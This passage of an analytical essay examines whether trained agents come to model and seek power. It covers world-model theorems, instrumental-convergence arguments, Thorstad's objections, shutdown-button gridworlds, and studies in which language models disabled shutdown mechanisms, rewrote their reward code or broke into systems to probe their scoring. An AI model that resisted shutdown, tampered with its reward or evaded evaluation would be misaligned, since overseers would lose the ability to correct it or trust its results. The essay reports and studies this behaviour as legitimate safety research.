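A less competent robot may switch too early or too late. At r = 69, the two choices succeed about 45% and 55% of the time. The worse choice is 82% as good as the better one, so a robot with a failure rate of 20% might take it. The gap widens quickly on either side of the switching point, which limits the damage. Richens and colleagues show that the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

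|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| Probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0 | 0.0045 |

The third row shows that an agent able to pursue goals with ten thousand sub-goals must contain an accurate model of common events, even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

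Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next moment without containing any such model. Suppose one lever opens the hatch 90% of the time and another 20%. The agent pulls the first lever, but it would do the same if the figures were 50% and 40%. Its choice shows which lever is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. Since the benefits of power tend to come late, an agent trained only for immediate results has the least reason to model them.

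### How much competence the theorem needs

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study agents that choose actions based on the current state and the goal. They prove that unless such an agent is optimal, its failure rate approaches 100% as the goals become deeper. They conclude that we should expect an agent's model to be accurate only for events that matter to goals it reliably achieves.

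They tested this in a maze with 625 positions. Their method identified the places where an agent's choices implied accurate knowledge. When they put a key and a door in such places, the agent took near-optimal routes to both. When they put a pen and paper elsewhere, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. These agents planned with an explicit map built from random exploration, so the experiment doesn't show that model-free training produces accurate pieces of a model. Researchers also need to know the true probability of an event before they can use the method to certify the agent's model of it.

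However, the original theorem's conclusion may still hold when its assumptions fail. Richens and colleagues used their procedure to extract models from agents in a small random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of these models. Their average error still fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

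The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Allowing randomness reduces accuracy somewhat and requires a failure rate below one half. At one half, the robot could choose every first turn by coin toss, which would reveal nothing about the hatch. Cifuentes also shows that very simple alternatives are enough, such as "the hatch opens five times in a row" or "it stays shut three times in a row".

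The result for partial observation is stranger, because it applies even to an agent that can't tell where it is. The lever goals have no deadline, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually pull the lever as often as required. The robot only has to make the right first turn, which requires knowing about the hatch.

But this result holds only if the goals refer to the real state of the world. If they refer to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same to it, the agent can perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the real state. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result. Most of the agents in the earlier cases pursued goals defined inside a game, so hidden facts about the computers running them never affected whether they succeeded.

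Success at a single task guarantees much less. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found successful agents whose models were inaccurate. Their finding is consistent with the theorem, which concerns competence at many goals. The theorem also concerns information anywhere in the agent's policy, whereas they tested the component that engineers had labelled the world model.

### What the theorem leaves open about power

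The theorem guarantees a model only of the environment in which the agent is competent. An agent that could achieve any goal on a Go board would contain an excellent model of Go, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would model anything else. A much larger simulated world would lead to a larger model, but the guarantee would still cover only that world.

An agent's model can omit rare events even within that edge. In the last row of the table, an event has a probability of 0.001 and the possible error is 0.0045, more than four times as large. A perfect agent could therefore contain a model in which the event never happens. The bound drops below 0.001 only when the goals have about 2,000 sub-goals. Lu and colleagues prove a tighter bound, which for a perfect agent is 1/(2(n + 1)), but even this drops below 0.001 only at a depth of 500. If operators seldom step in to stop an agent, their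 interventions may be this kind of event.

An agent could learn from reward what the theorem doesn't guarantee it will learn. An event that happens once in a thousand runs and loses the agent 10,000 points lowers its average score by 10 points, which may be enough to affect training. The theorem doesn't account for the size of such losses, because it treats every goal alike.

Permanent shutdown, and with it one of Carlsmith's two test questions, seems to fall outside the theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, because the proof requires the agent to return to the same situation and try the same action repeatedly. No agent can return from a permanent shutdown. Richens and colleagues don't discuss shutdown, so this is an inference from their assumptions. Other irreversible losses, such as the loss of an operator's trust, may fall outside the theorem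 for the same reason.

Developers could satisfy the assumption by restarting the agent after each shutdown and treating the restart as part of its world. The agent would then learn about interruptions that always end, like the three-second absence of a tagged player in XLand. It could still learn to avoid permanent shutdown, because if some training runs end early and earn less reward, training will discourage whatever led to those endings, whether or not the agent forms a model of them.

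Finally, an agent may contain information without planning with it. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the model is encoded in the policy. In the lever example, the experimenter, not the agent, asks a hundred hypothetical questions and works out the 0.7. Someone who always picks the better side of a bet on a bent coin reveals how bent it is, perhaps without ever thinking of a percentage. Showing that an agent plans with what it has encoded takes separate evidence, such as the interventions on the Sokoban network.

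### Reasons to expect a model of power

The theorem doesn't settle the question, so much depends on which environments developers will use and what those environments reward. Carlsmith relies most on the usefulness of planning with a broad understanding of the world, but he also gives two reasons why strategic awareness might appear without developers intending it.

Many useful jobs offer little training data, so the cheapest way to automate them may be to build one agent that learns new tasks quickly. Developers might train it among many other agents until it has a broad model of how the world works, and then adapt it to particular jobs. The agent would keep that model even in jobs that don't need it.

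The best reply draws on Carlsmith's own caution that a task may require less understanding or planning than it seems to. In 2021 he thought self-driving cars had little broad grasp of what is going on, though driving might seem to demand it. Squirrels bury nuts for the winter, and it is unclear how much planning this involves. An agent that learns new tasks quickly might likewise manage with good habits of exploration and no broad grasp of what is going on.

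His other reason is that understanding could be a by-product. A system that receives one kind of information might infer something strategically important that its designers didn't foresee. Suppose an agent schedules jobs on a company's servers and sees only the length of the queue and the time each job takes. If its own decisions take longer whenever the queue is long, it has evidence that it runs on the same servers. But the data has to contain such evidence, and training will reinforce the inference only if it improves the schedule.

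A further argument is that narrow environments eventually stop offering anything new to learn. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer. Its output is novel if, however much the observer has seen, something less predictable will come later, and learnable if seeing more of the system's history makes the next output easier to predict. Television static fails the first condition once the observer has learned its statistics, and a television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second.

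By this standard, AdA, the fast-adapting agent trained in XLand's successor, stopped being open-ended after about a month of training, when new abilities became scarce. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits in the task space and the size of the network. They expect POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, to stop being open-ended too once its agents can cross every course it can generate. Their proposed remedies include using the internet as a training environment and training simulators on video. An agent that learns by acting on the internet would encounter real companies, bank accounts and computers for hire, so its model could include power in Carlsmith's sense.

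This position paper argues about what superhuman AI would need but doesn't test what such agents would come to represent. One of its examples also weakens the link to power. The paper classes AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from, but all of those strategies were for playing Go. Endless new problems therefore don't widen an agent's model unless the problems involve new kinds of facts.

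Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that future agents will learn predominantly from their own experience instead of human data. Silver helped to create AlphaZero, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. Three parts of their proposal bear on power:

- Agents would learn from one long stream of experience. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they object that today's short sessions train a system to do well within a single session, with very little carried over to the next.
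- Rewards would come from measured results in the world. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* lists profit, exam results and energy consumption among their examples.
- Agents would build world models to predict the results of their actions, as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports, and plan with those predictions.

Silver and Sutton present this as a route to greater ability and make no claim about power-seeking. But an agent that worked for years to raise a company's profit would have time to benefit from extra money, computers and influence, and its predictions would improve if it understood them. However, their essay describes a programme rather than a result, and what an agent needs to understand depends on what it is rewarded for. An agent rewarded for cutting a building's energy consumption needs to understand boilers and weather,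 but may never do better by understanding people.

### Reasons to doubt it

An agent can't learn from a simulation what the simulation doesn't contain. XLand games, for example, contain no facts about electricity bills, however many of them an agent plays. One could reply that an agent might learn a general concept of power without encountering its real forms. If it had found in thousands of worlds that tools help with almost any goal and that being locked up gets in the way, it might recognise computing power as a similar help and shutdown as a similar obstacle soon after first encountering them.

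That reply relies on transfer, which has a poor record. Building forts didn't help the hide-and-seek agents learn to build shelters, and going from a simulated ramp to a real data centre would be a much bigger change. AdA's quick adaptation suggests that more varied training helps, but its new tasks used familiar kinds of objects and rules. No study described so far has tested whether a concept of power learned in simulation carries over to the real world.

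Training directly in the real world would avoid the problem of transfer, but it would be much slower. AlphaZero learned from millions of games within hours, whereas a company that rewards an agent with its quarterly profit can supply only 40 results in ten years. Richens and colleagues argue that training an agent to succeed at a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and that an agent that learns by acting can learn no faster than the world responds.

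Developers can gather experience of rare events faster by training many copies of an agent at once. If an event happens once in 1,000 trials and each trial takes a day, one agent needs about 27 years to see it ten times, while 1,000 copies that pool their experience need about ten days. Simulators learned from video could provide more practice, and text already describes many rare events, including shutdowns. These are good replies to the claim that learning a model of power would take too much experience, though they imply that much of the model might come from human records.

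Developers may also prefer to build narrower systems. Carlsmith notes that many valuable tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, that specialised systems are often more efficient, and that the danger may deter people. But he argues that some of the work people most want to automate, such as running a business or a political campaign, consists largely of finding and using the available sources of power.

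Specialisation may not prevent strategic awareness either. Carlsmith imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with several AI systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and others carry out parts of the plans. No single system need pursue the company's earnings, but together the systems plan to increase them, using a broad model of the world. Developers could also leave some of these tasks to people, who could then check the rest, though Carlsmith expects competition to push towards fuller automation as the human tasks become the slowest.

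The doubts are strongest for agents that learn only in closed simulations and weaker for agents that work in the real world for long periods, especially those that start with knowledge from text.

### When modelling power would pay

Training favours a model of power only if an agent earns more reward with one than without one. For example, a hypothetical agent earns 1 point for every hour of work on a server. It can spend the first three hours of a job setting up a second server, earning nothing, and then earn 2 points an hour.

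| Length of job | Points with one server | Points after adding a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 | 2 |
| 6 hours | 6 | 6 |
| 10 hours | 10 | 14 |

The agent must be able to change its own resources, and the job must last long enough for the change to produce a net gain. The training must also count the later hours, when that gain appears. If it counts only the first five hours of each job, the second server always looks like a loss, because the agent scores 4 points with it and 5 without it.

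These conditions don't require a model. If every job takes ten hours, the agent can learn the habit of always adding a server without representing what a server does. But suppose jobs last anywhere from 2 to 20 hours, and servers differ in speed and setup time. If the agent can see these details in advance, it will score best by predicting what an extra server would do for the particular job, which is close to Carlsmith's question about computing power.

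His other question requires someone who can stop the agent. Suppose an operator sometimes objects to the second server and shuts the agent down as soon as the server is ready, leaving it with no points. On a ten-hour job, adding the server then earns an average of 14 × (1 − q) points, where q is the probability of a shutdown. This beats the safe 10 points only if q is below about 29%. If q never changes, the agent needs only one stored number, as it did in the example of MuZero and the technician. But if some operators object to the expense and others to not being asked, and their instructions show which, the agent does better by predicting how each operator will react.

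Varying the forms that power takes in training is therefore as important as including resources and overseers. An agent that meets the same form in every episode can succeed by habit. But if the forms include money, passwords, computing time and a manager's goodwill, understanding what they have in common saves the agent from learning each one separately.

An agent that spends months working for a company encounters most of these conditions without anyone designing them. It has a budget, permissions that can grow or shrink, and supervisors who object to some things and not others. In a simulation, developers would have to build all of this in, and the agent's knowledge of simulated budgets and supervisors would count as strategic awareness only if the agent could apply it to real ones.

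## The reward-maximising agent in arguments about AI risk

Whether an agent comes to model power depends on its training, which the best-known arguments about AI risk mostly leave out. They are about what an agent would do if it already understood the world and chose whatever brought it the most reward or best achieved some other goal.

### Four versions of the maximiser

The purest version is AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter has developed since 2000. AIXI treats every computer program that fits its observations as a possible world and gives shorter programs more weight:

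value of an action = Σ 2^(−length of q) × (reward to come if q is the world)

The sum runs over the programs q, and a program of 10 bits counts four times as much as one of 12. The calculation assumes that AIXI will go on choosing by the same rule. No real computer could run AIXI, since it would have to consider infinitely many programs.

Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) starts with a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he argues, it would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of the danger to others, because more computing power would help it win more games and it couldn't win any while switched off. Omohundro assumes that the robot weighs its actions rationally and knows it is a machine that people can alter or turn off. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human but does none of these things, because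 its model covers only the board. This is compatible with Omohundro's argument, but it shows that his conclusion depends on what the robot knows about the world and hardly at all on its skill at chess.

Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *Superintelligence* (2014). Under his instrumental convergence thesis, almost any final goal, even making paperclips, gives an agent reason to survive, keep its goals unchanged, become more intelligent and gather resources. Bostrom's agent is superintelligent, so he can assume that it plans extremely well and has a good understanding of people.

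Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, returned to agents that maximise reward itself. In their example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is whatever number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. If the second hypothesis is right, this earns more reward than anything the agent could do for the world. The agent then has reason to use as much energy as it can get to stop people from ever removing the sheet.

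| Version | What the agent pursues | Assumed planning | Assumed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Reward | Perfect | Every computable world, but not itself as part of one |
| Omohundro | Any goal | Close to rational | The world, including its own hardware and goals |
| Bostrom | Almost any goal | Superhuman | The world, including people who might interfere |
| Cohen and colleagues | Reward | At least human-level, including well-chosen experiments | The machinery that delivers its reward |

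Cohen and colleagues are unusually explicit about their assumptions. Among other things, their argument requires the agent to have no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended, and to be able to win if people resist.

Carlsmith does not assume that the agent maximises reward. He treats these versions' assumptions about planning and the agent's model as separate conditions, which a system can fail to meet.

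### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this reasoning into a theorem. Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to permanent shutdown. The right door leads to a workshop with two benches, A and B, and the agent can stay at either one forever. It cares only about its average reward in the long run. If the three places carry rewards of 3, 2 and 0, there are six ways to assign them:

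| Shutdown | Bench A | Bench B | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Left |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | Right |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | Right |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | Right |

The right door is best in four cases out of six. In any assignment that makes shutdown best, swapping its reward with bench A's makes bench A best instead. Every assignment that favours the left door therefore has a partner that favours the right door, so the right door is best in at least as many assignments as the left, whatever the three rewards are.

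Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent can do from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of the best policy from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being there, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent has no choice of reward there. A state from which the agent can choose between two benches has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3. With nine benches, the power would be 9/10.

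The tendency can hold for more than a bare majority of reward functions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show that when an agent can either shut down or settle in one of three other places, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the reward assignments. They suggest that in Pac-Man, where a living player has thousands of possible futures, perhaps one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

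The result also depends on how much the agent values future reward. With γ = 0, it compares only the single next state behind each door, so the workshop loses its advantage. Even agents that give future reward a lot of weight don't always benefit from gaining power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, because a few functions with a lot to gain raise the average used to measure power.

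The theorem doesn't require the agent to know what power is. The optimal policy here consists of a few fixed instructions, such as "take the right door, then stay at bench A", which a small table could store. The theorem shows which behaviour would earn the most reward, but not that an agent would find that behaviour, or find it by planning.

It also covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. Turner and colleagues concede that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal; KataGo, for example, has lost to amateurs. They expect their main conclusions to extend further, and conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

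### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this falls well short of what the argument about AI risk needs. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents with those goals would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even an agent that does pursue power might stop far short of disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs a wide range of agents to want power badly enough to go that far.

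He also objects to the word "power", which in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales will seek power in this sense, and an agent that regards shutdown as best can seek power by shutting down.

His most inventive objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected rooms where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and can never leave. If the left door leads to 98 such rooms, the best of the 100 available places is in Dreamland for 98% of the ways to assign distinct rewards, so by the same counting argument most agents would walk in and stay. Either Dreamland works, and engineers have an easy way to contain dangerous agents, or a sophisticated agent would recognise that the rooms are all roughly equivalent. If the rooms are equivalent, counting states is a poor guide to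 agents' preferences, which also weakens the original conclusion about shutdown.

Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearranged versions of them. An agent with the rewards in the first row of the table takes the left door, and the other five rows don't affect it. Those rows matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead, but designers choose rewards deliberately. Similarly, someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Three of these four options are wrong, but a decent person is still unlikely to choose any of the three.

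To show that today's systems understand such things, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. This is the least convincing part of his case, because the refusal shows that the model can recognise the right reply in conversation, while his argument is about what agents do.

### How far the replies go

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) offers a partial defence. He sets reinforcement learning aside and considers an agent that maximises expected utility in a decision tree. Its goals are random, in the sense that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same assignment with the outcomes swapped around. The randomness represents our ignorance of the agent's goals, which is the natural answer to Thorstad's complaint about rearranged rewards. Counting possible goals is a way to predict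 what an agent will do when its goals are unknown, and someone who knows them should use them instead.

Tarsney proves that if one branch of the tree offers every prospect that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger branch. If the larger branch extends the range of prospects in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

The agent may also take risks to reach the larger branch. Suppose that branch is worth 0.9 to the agent and the smaller one 0.6, and that trying for the larger one has a probability p of leading instead to an outcome worth 0.1. The attempt has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.8p, so the agent makes it whenever p is below 37.5%.

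His argument for survival avoids the trouble with Dreamland because it doesn't involve counting states. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get much the same outcomes as if it had died, so surviving removes almost none of its prospects and usually adds some. But being locked in Dreamland removes prospects the agent would have had outside, however many rooms Dreamland has.

Tarsney acknowledges that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, and that in many of them we can't rank the options by any reasonable notion of power without knowing the agent's goals. If the larger branch offers more prospects but of a different kind, the guarantee weakens to "at least as likely". He thinks the tendency would be a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a realistic chance of near-absolute power. He doesn't claim that designers can't train the tendency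 away. The argument about risk depends on this being hard to do, or at least hard to confirm before deployment, and he considers that unsettled.

Turner and Tadepalli replied differently to the charge that the theorem describes only idealised agents. They speculated that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, so that most reward functions would still produce agents that seek power. As Thorstad points out, this goes well beyond anything they proved. Turner now thinks the theorems are informative about the goals an agent represents internally, and that it was a mistake to apply them to the reward function.

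The theorems make it reasonable to expect that power is useful to many possible agents, but they don't show how likely training is to produce an agent that wants power. Thorstad's objections are strongest on this second point.

### Learning to avoid the off switch

Small experiments show how training can produce this kind of behaviour without any concept of power. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies robots that people sometimes override. Suppose a robot earns 8 points for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for fetching boxes from outside. It often rains, and on half of the robot's trips outside a technician brings it back in, which leaves it with 2 points.

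Whether the robot learns to avoid the technician depends on its learning rule. A rule called Sarsa estimates the value of going outside from what actually happens next, so the estimate settles at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and the robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody interferes. Another rule, Q-learning, instead uses the best action available at the next step, whether or not the robot took it. With this rule, the robot learns from the uninterrupted trips that fetching is worth 10, and it keeps going outside. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, given enough exploration, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

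This works only if the learner treats the interruption as a change to its own actions. Any good learner that treats it as part of the environment will count it as a loss. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a task of this kind. The agent has to reach a goal through a corridor where an interruption leaves it stuck half the time, but it can take a detour over a button that turns the interruption off. Suppose reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step loses 1, getting stuck loses 100, the direct route takes 10 steps, and the route with the detour takes 14.

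Direct: 0.5 × (50 − 10) + 0.5 × (−100) = −30

Via the button: 50 − 14 = 36

An agent that learns by trial and error will come to press the button. It only needs to assign a higher number to the square that leads to the button than to the square that leads straight on. It doesn't have to represent an operator, an off switch or its own shutdown, because the points already include the effect of all three. Leike and colleagues tested two standard deep reinforcement-learning agents on their set of tasks, and neither could solve it satisfactorily.

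A habit like this is easier to contain than a plan. If engineers move the interruption to a new corridor with an unfamiliar kind of button, the agent has to start learning again, while a planner that understands interruption would look for the new button on its first attempt.

Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) measured power more broadly in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, which introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. It consists of 134 text adventures, with more than half a million scenes labelled for how much power a choice brings, how much harm it does and which ethical rules it breaks. Agents trained to score points in these games tended to gain power, lie and cause harm. The researchers could reduce this by steering the agents, but that usually lowered their scores. The power in these stories, such as money and social influence, is closer to Carlsmith's sense than anything on a chessboard.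 But human writers decided which choices the plots reward, so an agent may score high on power because the stories reward gaining it, and the labels don't show whether the agent foresaw how that power would be useful.

More recent tests use language models, which do know what shutdown is. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems, despite instructions not to interfere. The rate varied greatly with the wording and placement of the instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, reran a version of the test and found that the resistance disappeared when they instructed the models plainly that allowing shutdown took priority over the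 task. That suggests confusion about conflicting instructions more than a desire to survive. Still, the models found and disabled a mechanism that would have stopped them, whereas the gridworld agent could do that only after many failures.

### Does a trained agent want reward?

AIXI and the agent described by Cohen and colleagues pursue reward itself. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner argues that we shouldn't expect this of trained networks. During training, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may end up with a goal involving rubbish or bins, or with no particular goal. It would come to seek the reward signal itself only if computations about that signal had helped to produce the rewarded behaviour.

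Experiments have shown that an agent's goals can differ from what it is rewarded for. Thorstad cites an agent that was rewarded for opening chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

The agents in the earlier cases mostly support Turner. XLand's agent receives its goal as input but not its reward, and AlphaZero's network learns from game results but never receives them as input. The Sokoban network sometimes takes a longer route that happens to connect first, although every step reduces its reward. MuZero comes closest to a reward-maximiser, since it predicts rewards and searches for the actions that bring the most. But its model doesn't include the mechanism that delivers the reward, so MuZero can't plan to tamper with it.

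The usual answer to Turner is that this protection may not last. A capable planner that knows how training works can predict which outputs will score well. If it acts on those predictions, it earns more reward, and training strengthens the habit of thinking about reward. It might also seek a high score as a means to something else, such as keeping training from changing its other goals. Turner argues that reward doesn't automatically become the agent's goal, but he doesn't rule out that it sometimes will.

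There is some evidence that AI systems can come to target the process that scores them. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, 2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that they could cheat at, starting with flattery. In a small share of later trials, the models rewrote the code that calculated their reward, although nobody had trained them to do so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their evaluation scored them. Both cases involve systems that can represent how someone scores them, which the game-playing agents can't do, but neither case shows a settled desire for reward.

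Whether an agent wants reward or paperclips makes little difference to Carlsmith's argument, as long as power would help the agent get what it wants. The goal matters more when deciding what to guard. Cohen and colleagues' argument implies guarding the machinery that delivers the reward, but an agent that wants paperclips might ignore that machinery and try to take over factories.

### Internal search or a close-enough match

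An agent can pursue something other than its reward only if it pursues something at all, so a definition has to say what counts. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Carlsmith had this definition in mind when he declined to require an explicit objective function. Applied to the earlier cases, the two standards often disagree:

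| System | Internal search for an explicit objective | Close enough to planning |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Pluribus and Cicero | Yes, built by engineers | Yes |
| MuZero | Yes, in a learned model | Yes in Go, less clearly in Atari |
| Leela's network without tree search | Perhaps a comparison of two lines | Yes in ordinary chess |
| Sokoban network | Disputed, since it doesn't score routes by reward | Yes on familiar kinds of level |
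| AlphaStar | No evidence either way | Open question |
| GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3 | Yes when it writes a search program, otherwise unknown | Yes in those games |

Even the stricter standard is unclear in some cases. The chess transformers of Ruoss and colleagues come with a short program that scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. Under a literal reading of the standard, this program searches according to an explicit objective, although it never considers the opponent's reply.

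A definition that is neutral about architecture covers systems that a search-based definition could miss. If a network like AlphaStar ran a company and acquired money and influence early in every new market, including markets unlike any it trained in, its competitors would have the same reason to worry whether or not anyone could find a search process inside it.

The close-enough standard makes the claim harder to test. Researchers who suspect a search can look in the activations for candidate plans and their scores, though they may fail to find them, as Taufeeque and colleagues first did with the Sokoban network. The close-enough standard gives them nothing comparable to look for. If an agent does something that a planner with a given goal wouldn't do, a defender of the claim can always reply that the agent had a mistaken model or a different goal. Researchers could check that reply for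 KataGo because the program outputs its estimated chance of winning, and the estimate was plainly wrong, but most networks don't output anything similar.

To test an agent's behaviour fairly, researchers have to specify its supposed goal and model of its environment before predicting what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. For power-seeking, the most informative situations are ones where the agent could really gain power, but developers can't safely wait for these to arise in deployment. They have to simulate them, and a capable system may recognise the simulations as tests. Looking inside the network avoids that problem, but finding no search there wouldn't show that the system is safe, because it could have learned to act like a planner in some other way.
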